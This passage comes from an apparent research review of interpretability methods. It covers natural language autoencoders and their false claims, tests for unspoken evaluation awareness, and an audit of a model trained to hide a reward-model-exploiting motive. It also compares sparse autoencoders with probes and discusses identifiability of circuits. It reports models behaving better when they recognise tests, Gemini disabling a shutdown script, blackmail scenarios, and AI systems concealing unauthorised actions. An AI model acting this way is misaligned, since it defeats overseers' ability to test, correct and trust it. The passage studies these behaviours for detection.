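An NLA consists of two modified copies of the model under study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train them as follows:

1. One copy becomes the verbalizer. Its prompt asks for a description of an activation, and a program inserts the activation where the numbers for one of the prompt's words would normally go. The verbalizer then writes four or five short passages.
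2. The other copy becomes the reconstructor. It keeps only the layers up to the one that the activation came from, usually about two-thirds of the way through the model. It reads the verbalizer's text and produces an estimate of the original activation.
3. Both need a warm start, because an untrained verbalizer has never met an activation in place of a word and writes nonsense. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and lists what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. The researchers train the verbalizer to write these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to estimate the activations from the summaries.
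4. In the main stage, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation and earns more reward for those that lead to a better reconstruction. The reconstructor learns from the same descriptions. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to the style of the summaries.

The reward in step 4 depends on the reconstruction error, which is the squared distance between the original activation *h* and the reconstruction *ĥ*:

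error = ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

Researchers report progress as the fraction of variance explained:

variance explained = 1 − (average error ÷ average squared distance of activations from their mean)

If the average squared distance of activations is 0.50 from their mean and 0.15 from their reconstructions, the variance explained is 1 − 0.15 ÷ 0.50 = 0.70. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the mean scores 0. The warm start typically reached 0.3–0.4, and the finished NLAs in the paper reached 0.6–0.8.

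This calculation does not check whether the text is true, or even readable. In early runs without a warm start, some NLAs ended up producing garbled text while the variance explained kept rising. The warm start and the style penalty keep the text in normal English, but they don't reward it for being true.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* illustrates the problem with an invented two-part description. The first part identifies the activation as one that responds to apologetic words such as "sorry". The second part describes its role as marking the model's choice to break bad news gently. If the reconstructor can rebuild the activation from the first part alone, deleting the second does not lower the score. Replacing the second part with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only as far as the new words changed the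 reconstruction. A false account of the activation's role can therefore score as well as a true one. An intervention could distinguish the two accounts, because they predict different changes in what the model writes.

### What Anthropic found in the text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the NLAs of three Claude models on five tasks where they could predict what an activation should contain, such as a user's occupation when the conversation implied it. Scores rose during training, though some gains were small, such as from 83% to 86% on a classification task for Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers also checked whether the text contained a hidden code by paraphrasing it, shuffling its passages and translating it into French. These changes reduced the variance explained only slightly, which suggests most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

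Even so, the text contained many false claims about the input, and their rate stayed roughly flat during training. For a prompt containing only the first line of a rhyming couplet, the NLA's text included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt.

The researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 split the text into claims and check them against the input. Claims about the theme were right more often than claims about named people or things, or details such as quotations. The paper describes this ordering without percentages, but researchers who later retrained NLAs on another model quote its results for Opus 4.6 as 64% for themes, 28% for entities and 24% for details. If those figures are right, more than a third of the claims about themes were unsupported. Many of the false claims were near misses. For example, on a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA named a real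 chronicle that the passage didn't mention.

Claims were also more likely to be true if they recurred in the NLA's text for several neighbouring tokens. The researchers use this repetition as a sign of reliability, but it is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources, because neighbouring activations share much of their content and the same verbalizer reads them all, so it can repeat a mistake.

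Deleting a true claim increased the reconstructor's error more on average than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy for checking individual claims. Deleting a false claim related to the text also increased the error more than deleting an unrelated false one. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* takes this as a sign that the score is higher for claims closer to the subject, and that true claims do well because they are usually the closest.

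All of these results concern claims about the input, which anyone can check by reading the input. Researchers use NLAs for claims about what the model is doing with the input, and nobody has a comparable error rate for those claims.

### Changing the text to change the answer

Some claims about the model's processing can be tested by intervention. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Opus 4.6 usually ended the next line with "rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the NLA's text already mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese" throughout that text. They ran the reconstructor on both versions and took the difference:

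*Δ* = reconstruction from the edited text − reconstruction from the original text

Then they added this difference to the model's real activation at the line break:

new activation = *h* + *α* × ‖*h*‖ × *Δ* ÷ ‖*Δ*‖

The number *α* sets the strength of the change relative to the size of the activation. Once *α* reached 0.5, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the steering worked only about half the time, and some of the output was odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

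This is evidence that the activation affects the rhyme, as the NLA's text implied. But the edited text contained the word "mouse", so the change may have made the model more likely to write "mouse" anywhere, without altering a plan.

A second experiment avoided this problem. A user asked for a random odd number, while a line of code in the system prompt rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always answered with an even number and never mentioned the reward, though the NLA's text did. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in that text and steered the model with the difference. This produced odd numbers more often than steering in a random direction did. The edit named no number, so it could not have worked by promoting a particular answer. However, the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers note that the experiment does not seem to replicate through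 Anthropic's public interface.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the text captured the model's belief about what would be rewarded. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* accepts that the activation affected the choice but questions the word "belief". The activation might instead represent the instructions in the prompt or a leaning towards even numbers, and this steering would have the same effect in either case.

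### Tests of unspoken evaluation awareness

The same dispute matters more when researchers use NLAs to study evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use without mentioning the test. In a simulation where Opus 4.6 could blackmail an engineer, it declined without mentioning any suspicion, but the NLA's text included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

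Nobody can directly check what the model took the scenario to be, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made three changes that should raise or lower its suspicion and checked whether the NLA's text changed to match. For each transcript, they ran the NLA on 50 random tokens of the model's response and counted the transcript as showing awareness if a grading model flagged the NLA's text for any of those tokens.

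- They compared tests with ordinary use. More than 5% of transcripts counted as aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned being tested. According to Anthropic, the rate was 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding, 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding benchmark, and under 1% on conversations with users.
- They steered the model towards or away from a direction associated with being tested. On all six evaluations they tried, the rate rose in the first case and fell in the second.
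- They had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic. One multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. The rate stayed the same or fell on every evaluation, although several of the differences were within the noise.

The percentages depend heavily on the rule for counting. Suppose the grader wrongly flagged one piece of NLA text in every 1,000. With 50 pieces per transcript and independent errors, 1 − 0.999⁵⁰ of transcripts, or about 5%, would contain at least one flagged piece even if the model never recognised a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that their rule is arbitrary and use the rates only for comparisons. The method also misses cases. On the blackmail test, the model mentioned being tested more often than the NLA text showed awareness of a test, and even the NLA text for tokens next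 to such a remark often showed none.

The comparisons are good evidence that the text responds to some difference between tests and ordinary use, but weaker evidence of what that difference is. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points out that an activation representing artificial prompts or the layout of a benchmark would respond to all three changes in the same way. Some of the text that counted as aware fits this reading. For example, "Consistent with swebench task format" could reflect recognition of a familiar kind of problem without any suspicion of being watched.

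### False text that reconstructs almost as well

The warm start offers a direct test of whether reconstruction favours true text. In 2026, researchers retrained an NLA on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, using Anthropic's code and a fifth of the documents. They trained one version normally. For the other, they told Claude to write summaries that were related to each passage but entirely false. For a passage about Latin American textile art, for example, Claude wrote that the craft came from fishing villages in fourteenth-century Portugal.

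| | Normal summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructor's variance explained after the warm start, from Claude's text | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Variance explained at the end of training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims at the end of training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

Training with false summaries produced an NLA that reconstructed activations almost as well as the normal one, although Claude Opus 4.8 judged 99.3% of its claims about 1,000 new passages to be untrue. The normal NLA also became less accurate as its reconstruction improved.

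Training did remove some kinds of bad text. When every summary ended with a demand for the destruction of Carthage, the demand disappeared within 100 training steps. When Claude worked a love of Carthage into the summaries themselves, only 0.6% of the NLA's descriptions still mentioned it after 200 steps. These remarks contained no information about the particular activation and took up part of a limited word count. Training therefore discards text that doesn't help reconstruction, but it can still keep false text if that text helps.

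One explanation is that a small amount of accurate text accounts for most of the score. Claude nearly always quoted the final word of a passage correctly, even when told to get everything wrong. An NLA whose warm start used only the last paragraph of each summary, the one about the final word, still scored 0.67.

The NLA for Opus 4.6 is far more accurate than the one for this small, dated model, even though it explained less of the variance (0.61 against 0.70). The share of variance explained therefore doesn't show which NLA has the more accurate text. The replication also doesn't seem to have been unusually bad. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested the NLA that Anthropic itself released for Qwen2.5-7B and found that 92.6% of its claims were unsupported by the input.

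Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested a released NLA for the same model by changing one claim at a time to a false alternative. Reconstruction from the original text scored 0.84, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, but changing a claim noticeably affected the reconstruction for only about 2% of the 1,517 claims. This figure is a lower bound, because the test often missed information that Dingeto knew to be present. Paraphrasing the text hardly affected the score, but masking the content words destroyed it, so Dingeto concludes that the score reflects the text's gist rather than its specific facts.

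Dingeto also trained small NLAs on stories made from templates, where the facts behind every activation were known. In all five runs of standard training, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes, in which a false word carried real information. For example, "mirror" might always mean that the story contained a key. Dingeto found the codes by switching to a reconstructor that had never seen the verbalizer's output. The share of coded claims that affected the reconstruction then fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23, while true claims kept their effect. Shuffling a description would not remove a coded word, and translating it might not either, so Anthropic's tests for hidden codes could miss codes of this kind. Nobody has shown that large NLAs use such codes.

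### More training and more false claims

Anthropic found that the rate of false claims stayed flat. Lek and colleagues repeated Anthropic's training on three open models and tracked an index that combined the share of unsupported claims with the number of writing faults. The index rose with the variance explained, with correlations of 0.78 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.96 for Gemma 3 12B and 0.90 for Apertus 8B. The two studies used different models and judges, so one result doesn't refute the other. But neither shows the decline in false claims that we would expect if training for reconstruction favoured true claims.

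The text also became more informative over the same period. In one test, a judging model read only the NLA's description of a passage and answered questions about the passage. Its answers improved as the NLA was trained, even when it had to tell apart closely related passages, such as one in which Alice lends Bob a book and one in which Bob lends it to Alice. A description can be informative even when some of its details are false. For a passage that gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, the NLA's text gave "Kristopher Ellis" and "Tracy Ellzell", but a reader could still gather that the passage was about someone's real name.

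Lek and colleagues blame part of the problem on asking the reconstructor for a single best guess. If activations and guesses all have length 1, the smallest average error that any guess can achieve is:

2 − 2 × (length of the average of all activations that fit the text)

Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. Without any text, the best guess is the average of the four, which is zero, and its error is 2. A true description that says "horizontal" rules out two of the four, but left and right also average to zero, so the best possible error is still 2. A description can therefore be true and informative without reducing the error.

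Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation as well as the text, and rewards text that helps it remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies halfway between "up" and "right", the word "horizontal" is now enough for the reconstructor to recover "right". The table compares the final versions of both methods. In the classification task, a judging model has to state facts about the input, such as its topic or tense.

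| Model | Unsupported claims, standard NLA | Unsupported claims, Flow-NLA | Classification accuracy, standard → Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% → 80.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2% → 83.8% |
| Apertus 8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% → 78.4% |

Flow-NLA reduces the number of unsupported claims without making the text much less useful, but most claims are still unsupported. Its reward, too, depends on predicting the activation, not on whether the text is true. Lek and colleagues warn that other differences between the training runs may account for some of the improvement.

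Researchers can directly reward a natural language autoencoder (NLA) for making true claims. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 score each description against the passage and likely continuations, and added that score to the reward. When they used this extra reward throughout training, false claims became rarer, but mainly because the descriptions became vague. For example, the NLA described an announcement about a Korean language programme as an academic event "likely" to be in a university setting. Using the extra reward only for the last 50 steps of training made the claims much more accurate with little increase in vagueness.

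This fix doesn't cover the claims that matter most for safety. Under its instructions, Claude Opus 4.8 gives no credit or penalty for claims it can't check against the text, such as those about the model's inner state. An NLA trained this way could become very accurate about a passage without becoming any more accurate about how the model interprets it.

Bazzani and Mossing also found that better reconstruction doesn't always make an NLA more useful. Scores on all their tests improved during the first 100 steps of training. After that, reconstruction continued to improve, but the NLAs became worse at naming the method behind the answer to a maths problem and at conveying when a book was written. The researchers suggest that such information may not help reconstruction enough for the NLAs to keep including it in the text.

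### Whether other methods can check the leads

Anthropic responds to these results by saying that it looks for independent confirmation and doesn't rely on the text alone. This has worked well when another method was available. NLA text pointed researchers to the training data behind a model's odd habit of switching languages, and to a remembered answer that overrode the result from a rigged calculator. In both cases they found confirming evidence outside the text. NLAs have also helped auditing agents discover a motive planted in a model. A few good leads can save a lot of work, even if most of the claims in a text are false.

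*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* objects that this reply is soundest for ordinary behaviour, which researchers can already study in other ways. They want NLAs for studying hidden goals, strategic deception and unspoken awareness of tests. In a production model, researchers have no known answer about these to check the NLA's text against, so the text remains a lead.

A check is more useful the more often false leads fail it. As an invented example, suppose 25 of 100 leads are true, and a check confirms 80% of the true ones and 5% of the false ones. It confirms 20 true leads and about 4 false ones, so a confirmed lead has an 84% chance of being true. Now suppose the check instead confirms 60% of the false leads, because a related but different account predicts the same result. It then confirms 20 true leads and 45 false ones, so the chance is 31%, barely above the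 original 25%. The three tests of evaluation awareness resemble the first check when used to support the claim that the model distinguishes tests from ordinary use, but they resemble the second when used to support the claim that it believes it is being watched.

Those who raise the objection also propose a check that takes little work, based on the rhyme experiment. A researcher edits the part of the text that describes the activation's role and runs the reconstructor again. If the reconstruction doesn't change, the score gave that part no support, and the researcher marks it as unverified. If it does change, the researcher steers the model with the difference and compares its behaviour with what the text predicted. This tests the predicted effect, but not the choice of words such as "belief". They also want NLA reports to separate text that identifies an activation from text about its role,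 and to state the rate of false claims about the input as a minimum for the rate among claims that nobody can check. They admit that this minimum is a guess, because the two rates may differ.

Dingeto proposes changing the model under study so that an NLA's claims can be checked independently. During training, extra components reward the model for keeping chosen facts in a form that a simple probe can read. On Pythia-160M, a very small language model, a separately trained probe could then distinguish an NLA's true claims about those facts from its false ones. When Dingeto edited the text to raise its reconstruction score while keeping it false, the probe still ranked true claims above false ones 95% of the time. On the unmodified model, a probe did no better than chance. This check requires control over the model's training, and someone has to choose the facts in advance, which loses much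 of the advantage of NLAs, that they can bring up things nobody thought to look for.

None of these checks helps when the text fails to mention something. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to apply one to every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. What the text reveals also depends on the layer. Bazzani and Mossing tested models trained to keep a secret word, and for six of the words, their standard NLA revealed the secret more reliably from an early layer than from the layer it was trained to read. An auditor who finds no sign of deception in NLA text may have sampled the wrong tokens or the wrong layer, so the result is only weak evidence that there was no deception.

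## The view that an explanation is tested by what it helps people do

An auditor might reasonably use an NLA whose text is mostly false if audits succeed more often with it than without it. Some researchers apply this standard to every kind of explanation, whether it is a circuit, a neuron label or a sentence. They trust a method to the extent that it beats the simplest alternative on a task that can be scored.

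### The case for measuring results

Google DeepMind's interpretability team set out this position in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team had been trying to reverse-engineer networks as completely as possible, but came to think that this goal was still far out of reach and that researchers easily fool themselves about their progress towards it. It now prefers to start from a real goal, such as finding out whether a model is scheming against its users. Nobody can measure progress on that directly, so the team picks a proxy task that has a clear score and that researchers can attempt on today's models. A proxy task is good if success on it would convince the team that it had moved closer to the real goal. The task can also be to test a falsifiable prediction from an explanation, so this view is compatible with the interventions that circuit researchers use.

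The team's main example is Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's alignment tests found no misaligned behaviour, but only because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaving well in them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with being tested from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. SAEs did no better than this simple steering, despite the work the field had put into them. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) uses the same case to argue for tying research to tasks. The 8% figure is probably closer to the truth than zero, but it doesn't measure how the model behaves in ordinary use, because steering can disturb a model in other ways too.

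DeepMind's researchers also recommend trying prompts, steering, probes and the model's written reasoning before anything more elaborate. They followed this advice when Gemini 2.5 Pro seemed to resist shutdown. The model was solving maths problems in a computer terminal and had learned that it would be shut down before it could finish. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused, because it couldn't both finish the problems and accept the shutdown. When the researchers added an instruction that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied, and they investigated no further. Their explanation had predicted the effect of a deliberate change, which is good evidence for it but isn't conclusive, because a model that resisted on purpose might also have complied once the instructions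 were no longer ambiguous.

The team credits several people with making these points earlier, including Stephen Casper. In 2023 Casper complained that interpretability papers often presented hypotheses as conclusions, and that researchers designed their own tests, so they could choose ones that made their methods look good. Suppose a neuron seems to detect dogs. In Casper's view, calling it a dog detector means little to an engineer until somebody does something useful with that label, such as removing the neuron and finding out what the network can no longer do.

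### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team has also moved towards research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team made this shift over the past year. It used to aim mainly to understand neural networks fully, by splitting them into readable components and describing how these interact. It now wants to detect misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't mention and to find the causes of unwanted behaviour, though it still does basic research on how models think and generalise.

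One reason Lindsey gives is that people may catch fewer problems by reading what models write, because models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators of such incidents need to know what the model was "thinking" or what in the context led to its decision.

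These are mainly reasons to work on different problems, whereas DeepMind's argument is about how to judge methods. They also limit some of DeepMind's advice. Reading the model's written reasoning was enough to explain the shutdown case, but that will work less often if models write down less of their reasoning.

Some of DeepMind's later work explains a model's behavior by its training data rather than its activations. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) looked for the training examples that gave Gemini unwanted traits, including confusion about dates and a tendency to blackmail in a contrived scenario. For some small sets of prompts, having a different model write the example answers removed both traits, while deleting the prompts did not. The evidence that the traits came from the model that wrote the original answers is that replacing those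 answers removed them. Engels and Nanda still don't know which features of the remaining data let traits through when they delete examples.

### Sparse autoencoders against plain probes

DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). It measured progress mainly by how closely an SAE's reconstruction matched the original activations for a given number of active features. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* lists relying on this measure among the team's tactical mistakes, because nobody could tell what practical difference a somewhat smaller reconstruction error made.

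The team learned more when it tested SAEs on practical tasks. It had predicted that a classifier built from a few readable features would handle unfamiliar inputs better than an ordinary probe, which can use the whole activation. In March 2025 it reported a test on detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. A single SAE feature could not fit the training examples. A classifier using about 20 features fit them and also worked on new prompts of the same kind, but on unfamiliar kinds of prompt it did distinctly worse than the probe, which was almost perfect. SAEs also did poorly at unlearning, which means removing chosen knowledge from a model.

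But the comparison favors probes, because researchers have to know what they are looking for before they can label examples for a probe. SAEs have helped researchers find things they weren't looking for, such as features that show whether a model knows facts about a named person or thing. The team concluded that SAEs are a powerful tool for discovery, but that researchers with a clear thing to study do better to build a dataset for it. It cut back its SAE research because the results didn't seem to justify the field's investment.

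### Tests with known answers

A discovery is harder to score than a classifier because a surprising finding may be wrong, so researchers build test cases where they already know the answer. Some use tiny networks with a built-in circuit, as Miller and colleagues did, but these networks are far simpler than a language model.

FIND, a benchmark that Schwettmann and colleagues released in 2023, tests descriptions of single parts of a model. It uses constructed functions in place of neurons, so the correct description of each is known. A language model that could run its own experiments on a function often worked out its overall behaviour. But it tended to miss local details, such as odd behaviour in a small part of the input range, and neuron labels often miss such details too.

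MIB, a 2025 benchmark, scores methods on whether they find the circuit (the set of connections) or the internal variables that a real language model relies on for a task. The best methods for finding circuits either estimated each connection's effect from gradients or learned which connections the model could do without. Distributed alignment search, which looks for the part of an activation that carries a variable the researchers have already defined, was best at finding variables. SAE features did no better than plain neurons, which agrees with DeepMind's conclusion that SAEs have little advantage once people know what they want to find.

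Casper and colleagues tested whether interpretability tools help people identify 12 triggers the researchers had hidden in an image classifier. People tried to identify each trigger in a multiple-choice test, using images produced by nine tools. Even with the better tools, they were right less than half the time on average.

Bazzani and Mossing tested NLAs on facts that were known but not stated in the text: a blogger's age, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to identify these facts from either the text itself or an NLA's descriptions of the model's own activations on that text. It did better with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 wordings of the question, so its activations contained information that it couldn't report when asked directly. However, Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B with the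 text alone, which leaves less for an NLA to add. An auditor who can have a stronger model read the transcript should therefore try that first.

### The auditing experiment

The most realistic test of NLAs so far is an audit of a model organism. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a planted motive to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. Its developers first trained it on documents about an invented University of Oxford paper. According to these documents, all reward models share 52 preferences, such as liking recipes that include chocolate and disliking advice to see a doctor. The developers then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so.

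The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had no information about earlier experiments with the model it was auditing. Its tools varied between runs and included conversation with the model, an SAE, an NLA and a search of the training data. A report succeeded only if it established the root cause, which was that the model knew of its biases as a documented flaw of reward models. Discovering only that the model put chocolate in every recipe was not enough. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports using a fixed rubric, which two researchers had adjusted until the grader agreed with their own judgements of 22 reports.

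The researchers trained both the SAE and the NLA on general text that didn't include the invented documents. In an earlier study, agents had succeeded with an SAE trained on the model's own data, but failed with one whose training data lacked those documents. This suggested the SAE might be little more than a complicated way to search the data. The NLA had an advantage because it started as a copy of the audited model, so it had absorbed some of what the documents taught.

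| Training data the agent could search | Without an NLA | With an NLA |
|---|---|---|
| None | Fewer than 3% of audits succeeded | 12–15% succeeded |
| Early training data only, including the invented documents | Search alone did well | No benefit |
| All training data | Less successful than with early data only | More audits succeeded |

The percentages come from Anthropic's summary of the experiment. SAEs didn't reliably help in any condition. They revealed features for single quirks, such as chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected the quirks. When an agent succeeded with an NLA and no training data, it typically got the model to show a quirk and then ran the NLA over the response. The NLA's text described the behaviour as something like a known bias of reward models. NLAs helped agents connect the quirks, but not find significantly more of them.

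How much the NLA helped depended on which training data the agent could search. With no training data, the agent's success rate was at least nine percentage points higher with the NLA than with the other tools. The NLA added nothing when the agent could search the early data, because a query such as "reward model" found the invented documents almost immediately. Agents did worse with all the data than with only the early data, because they expected the problem to come from the later stages of training and spent most of their time searching there. The success rates therefore reflect the agent's search habits as well as its tools.

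A success rate of 12–15% also means that most audits failed. If ten independent audits each had a 13% chance of naming the motive, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.87¹⁰, or about 75%. But the auditor would have no answer key to show which of the ten reports was right.

The researchers' knowledge of the answer also affected their choice of layer. They trained the NLA on a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. Explanations from NLAs trained on the usual layer, two-thirds of the way through, often mentioned particular quirks but did not mention reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose, so NLAs would probably do worse in a first audit than they did in this experiment.

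### Simpler methods on the same problems

NLAs have done less well at showing why a model gave an answer. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether a reader could tell if a hint in the prompt had caused the answer. A linear probe found this information in the activation, but monitors that read the NLA's text recovered little of it. The logit lens and an activation oracle also fell short of the probe.

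Bazzani and Mossing ran a similar test. They gave Qwen3-8B a set of 30 multiple-choice questions with a symbol beside each correct option, then a final question with the symbol beside a wrong one. When the model got the final question wrong, they removed the symbol to see whether the model's answer changed. A judge then had to work out from the NLA's text alone whether the symbol had influenced the model. The judge's score stopped improving after the first 100 steps of NLA training, and changes to the NLA's design didn't raise it.

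Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. They cite a 2026 study in which several methods that read activations, including NLAs, were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether editing a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Denamganaï's probe suggests instead that, at least for hints, the activations contain the information but the NLA's text leaves it out. If so, an auditor with a specific question and labelled examples should use a probe.

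A simple method can also help an auditor choose which tokens of a long transcript to run an NLA on. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of choosing on 4.7 million NLA descriptions. The threats were concealment and prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into text that a model reads. A method that used only the structure of the chat usually picked more relevant positions than methods that used signals from the model's computation. On three of four datasets, reading 5% of the positions was almost as likely to turn up a description of the threat as reading all of them.

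### Useful tools and true explanations

In the auditing experiment, invented details in the NLA's text did little harm because the agent needed to notice only one theme and could question the model about it. The agent's success rate would not justify quoting a single sentence of NLA text as proof of what a model believed. Jacovi and Goldberg's highlights are an extreme case of the same problem, because they showed users when to trust a model even though they were meaningless.

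*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that judging methods by task scores rewards whatever beats the baseline, whether or not it helps anyone understand a model. It argues that NLAs fail by both standards, since nobody can trace which part of an activation led to the text, and the text can describe made-up thoughts when it is supposed to be used to monitor real ones. A commenter on DeepMind's post worries that asking researchers to explain in advance how their work will have an impact discourages the most important discoveries, and doubts that Newton or Darwin could have done so. DeepMind's researchers accept that undirected research might lead to breakthroughs, and they disagree about how much of it to do. But they expect the field to do too much of it, because it is the work many researchers enjoy most.

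A method can also do well on the proxy task and still fail at the real goal. DeepMind's researchers point out that a lie detector that only flags a model writing "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception.

This problem is serious with planted traits. Model organisms may have odd quirks that don't carry over to real models, so DeepMind's team holds research on them to a higher standard. Anthropic says it reads its auditing results cautiously for a similar reason. The audited model had learned from documents that described its biases in words, so the NLA could reproduce their wording. A model that picked up a bad motive from ordinary training might have no such phrase for it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also suggest that a model may be unable to put some of the information in its activations into words at all, such as the trigger for a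 hidden behaviour.

The best reply to these objections is that comparisons with simple baselines show early when a tool isn't helping. DeepMind's researchers recall that after six months on SAEs, they had learned little about whether SAEs could make any activation readable. They learned far more from practical tasks, and now try to find out within two weeks whether a new line of research is working. Failure on an artificial task can be informative even when success would prove little. The SAE trained on general text missed a motive that people had planted and described at length in writing, so an auditor would need some other reason to rely on it to find a motive that nobody has described.

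## Whether passing an intervention test shows an explanation is the right one

A tool can be useful to an auditor who doesn't know whether its explanations are true, but usefulness isn't enough to justify trusting circuits before other kinds of explanation. That case relies on passing an intervention test being a sign that the circuit is right. The main challenge is that contradictory explanations can all pass.

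Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and stated assumptions leave only one possible value for it. If we know only that *p* + *q* = 5, then *p* is not identifiable, however precisely we measure the sum. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to neural networks, calling an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that passes the chosen tests. The paper counts two explanations of the same behaviour as incompatible if they propose different algorithms, or the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

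### Counting every explanation of a small network

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit.

They first looked for circuits that gave the right answers with the rest of the network removed, and found 85. They then looked for logic gates, such as AND or OR, that matched each neuron's activations. The circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, and 45,543 in total.

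They also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for neurons that could hold its intermediate values. To test a match, researchers swap the value of those neurons between two runs and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts:

interchange intervention accuracy = swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer ÷ all swaps

In the XOR network, they tried only two algorithms:

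- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- (A and not B) or (B and not A)

They found 159 ways of matching these to neurons with a perfect score, and both algorithms were among them.

Both algorithms can pass even though they predict different results, because researchers test each one on the neurons they have matched to it, and different neurons can fit different predictions. Suppose both inputs are 1, and we swap in an intermediate value from a run where both are 0. If the value is "not (A and B)", it changes from 0 to 1, and so does the answer. If it is "A and not B", it is 0 in both runs, so the answer stays the same.

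The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first search. The algorithm-first search found exactly one explanation in fewer than 2% of the networks, and the circuit-first search did so in none.

The circuit counts probably overstate the problem. A circuit passed if it gave the right answers, so the whole network would pass too. The minimality and completeness tests that Wang and colleagues used would rule out some of the 85 circuits. The 159 matches are harder to dismiss because they passed tests that intervened on intermediate values.

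The implications of these counts for language models are less clear. Networks trained on several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates, so a language model, which learns far more than four tasks, might have fewer too. But Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale has to show why.

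### A patch that opens an unused path

A patch can also give the right output for the wrong reason. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this happens when researchers patch one direction in activation space instead of a whole head or layer. Such a patch changes an activation *h* only along a direction *v* of length 1, using the activation *h*′ from another run:

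patched activation = *h* + (*v*·*h*′ − *v*·*h*) × *v*

Here *v*·*h* measures how far *h* extends along *v*. Their example is a tiny network that copies a number *x* to its output through three hidden units:

hidden units = (*x*, 0, *x*)

output = 0 × *h*₁ + 2 × *h*₂ + 1 × *h*₃ = *x*

Only *h*₃ carries the signal. The unit *h*₁ is disconnected, since it varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The unit *h*₂ is dormant, since it could change the output but is always 0.

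Suppose a researcher patches from a run with *x* = 5 into a run with *x* = 1, along the direction halfway between *h*₁ and *h*₂.

1. The two runs differ along this direction because *h*₁ differs, although *h*₂ is 0 in both.
2. The patch moves the activation along the direction, which raises *h*₁ and *h*₂ equally. The hidden units go from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1).
3. The output ignores the change in *h*₁ but counts *h*₂ twice, so it becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

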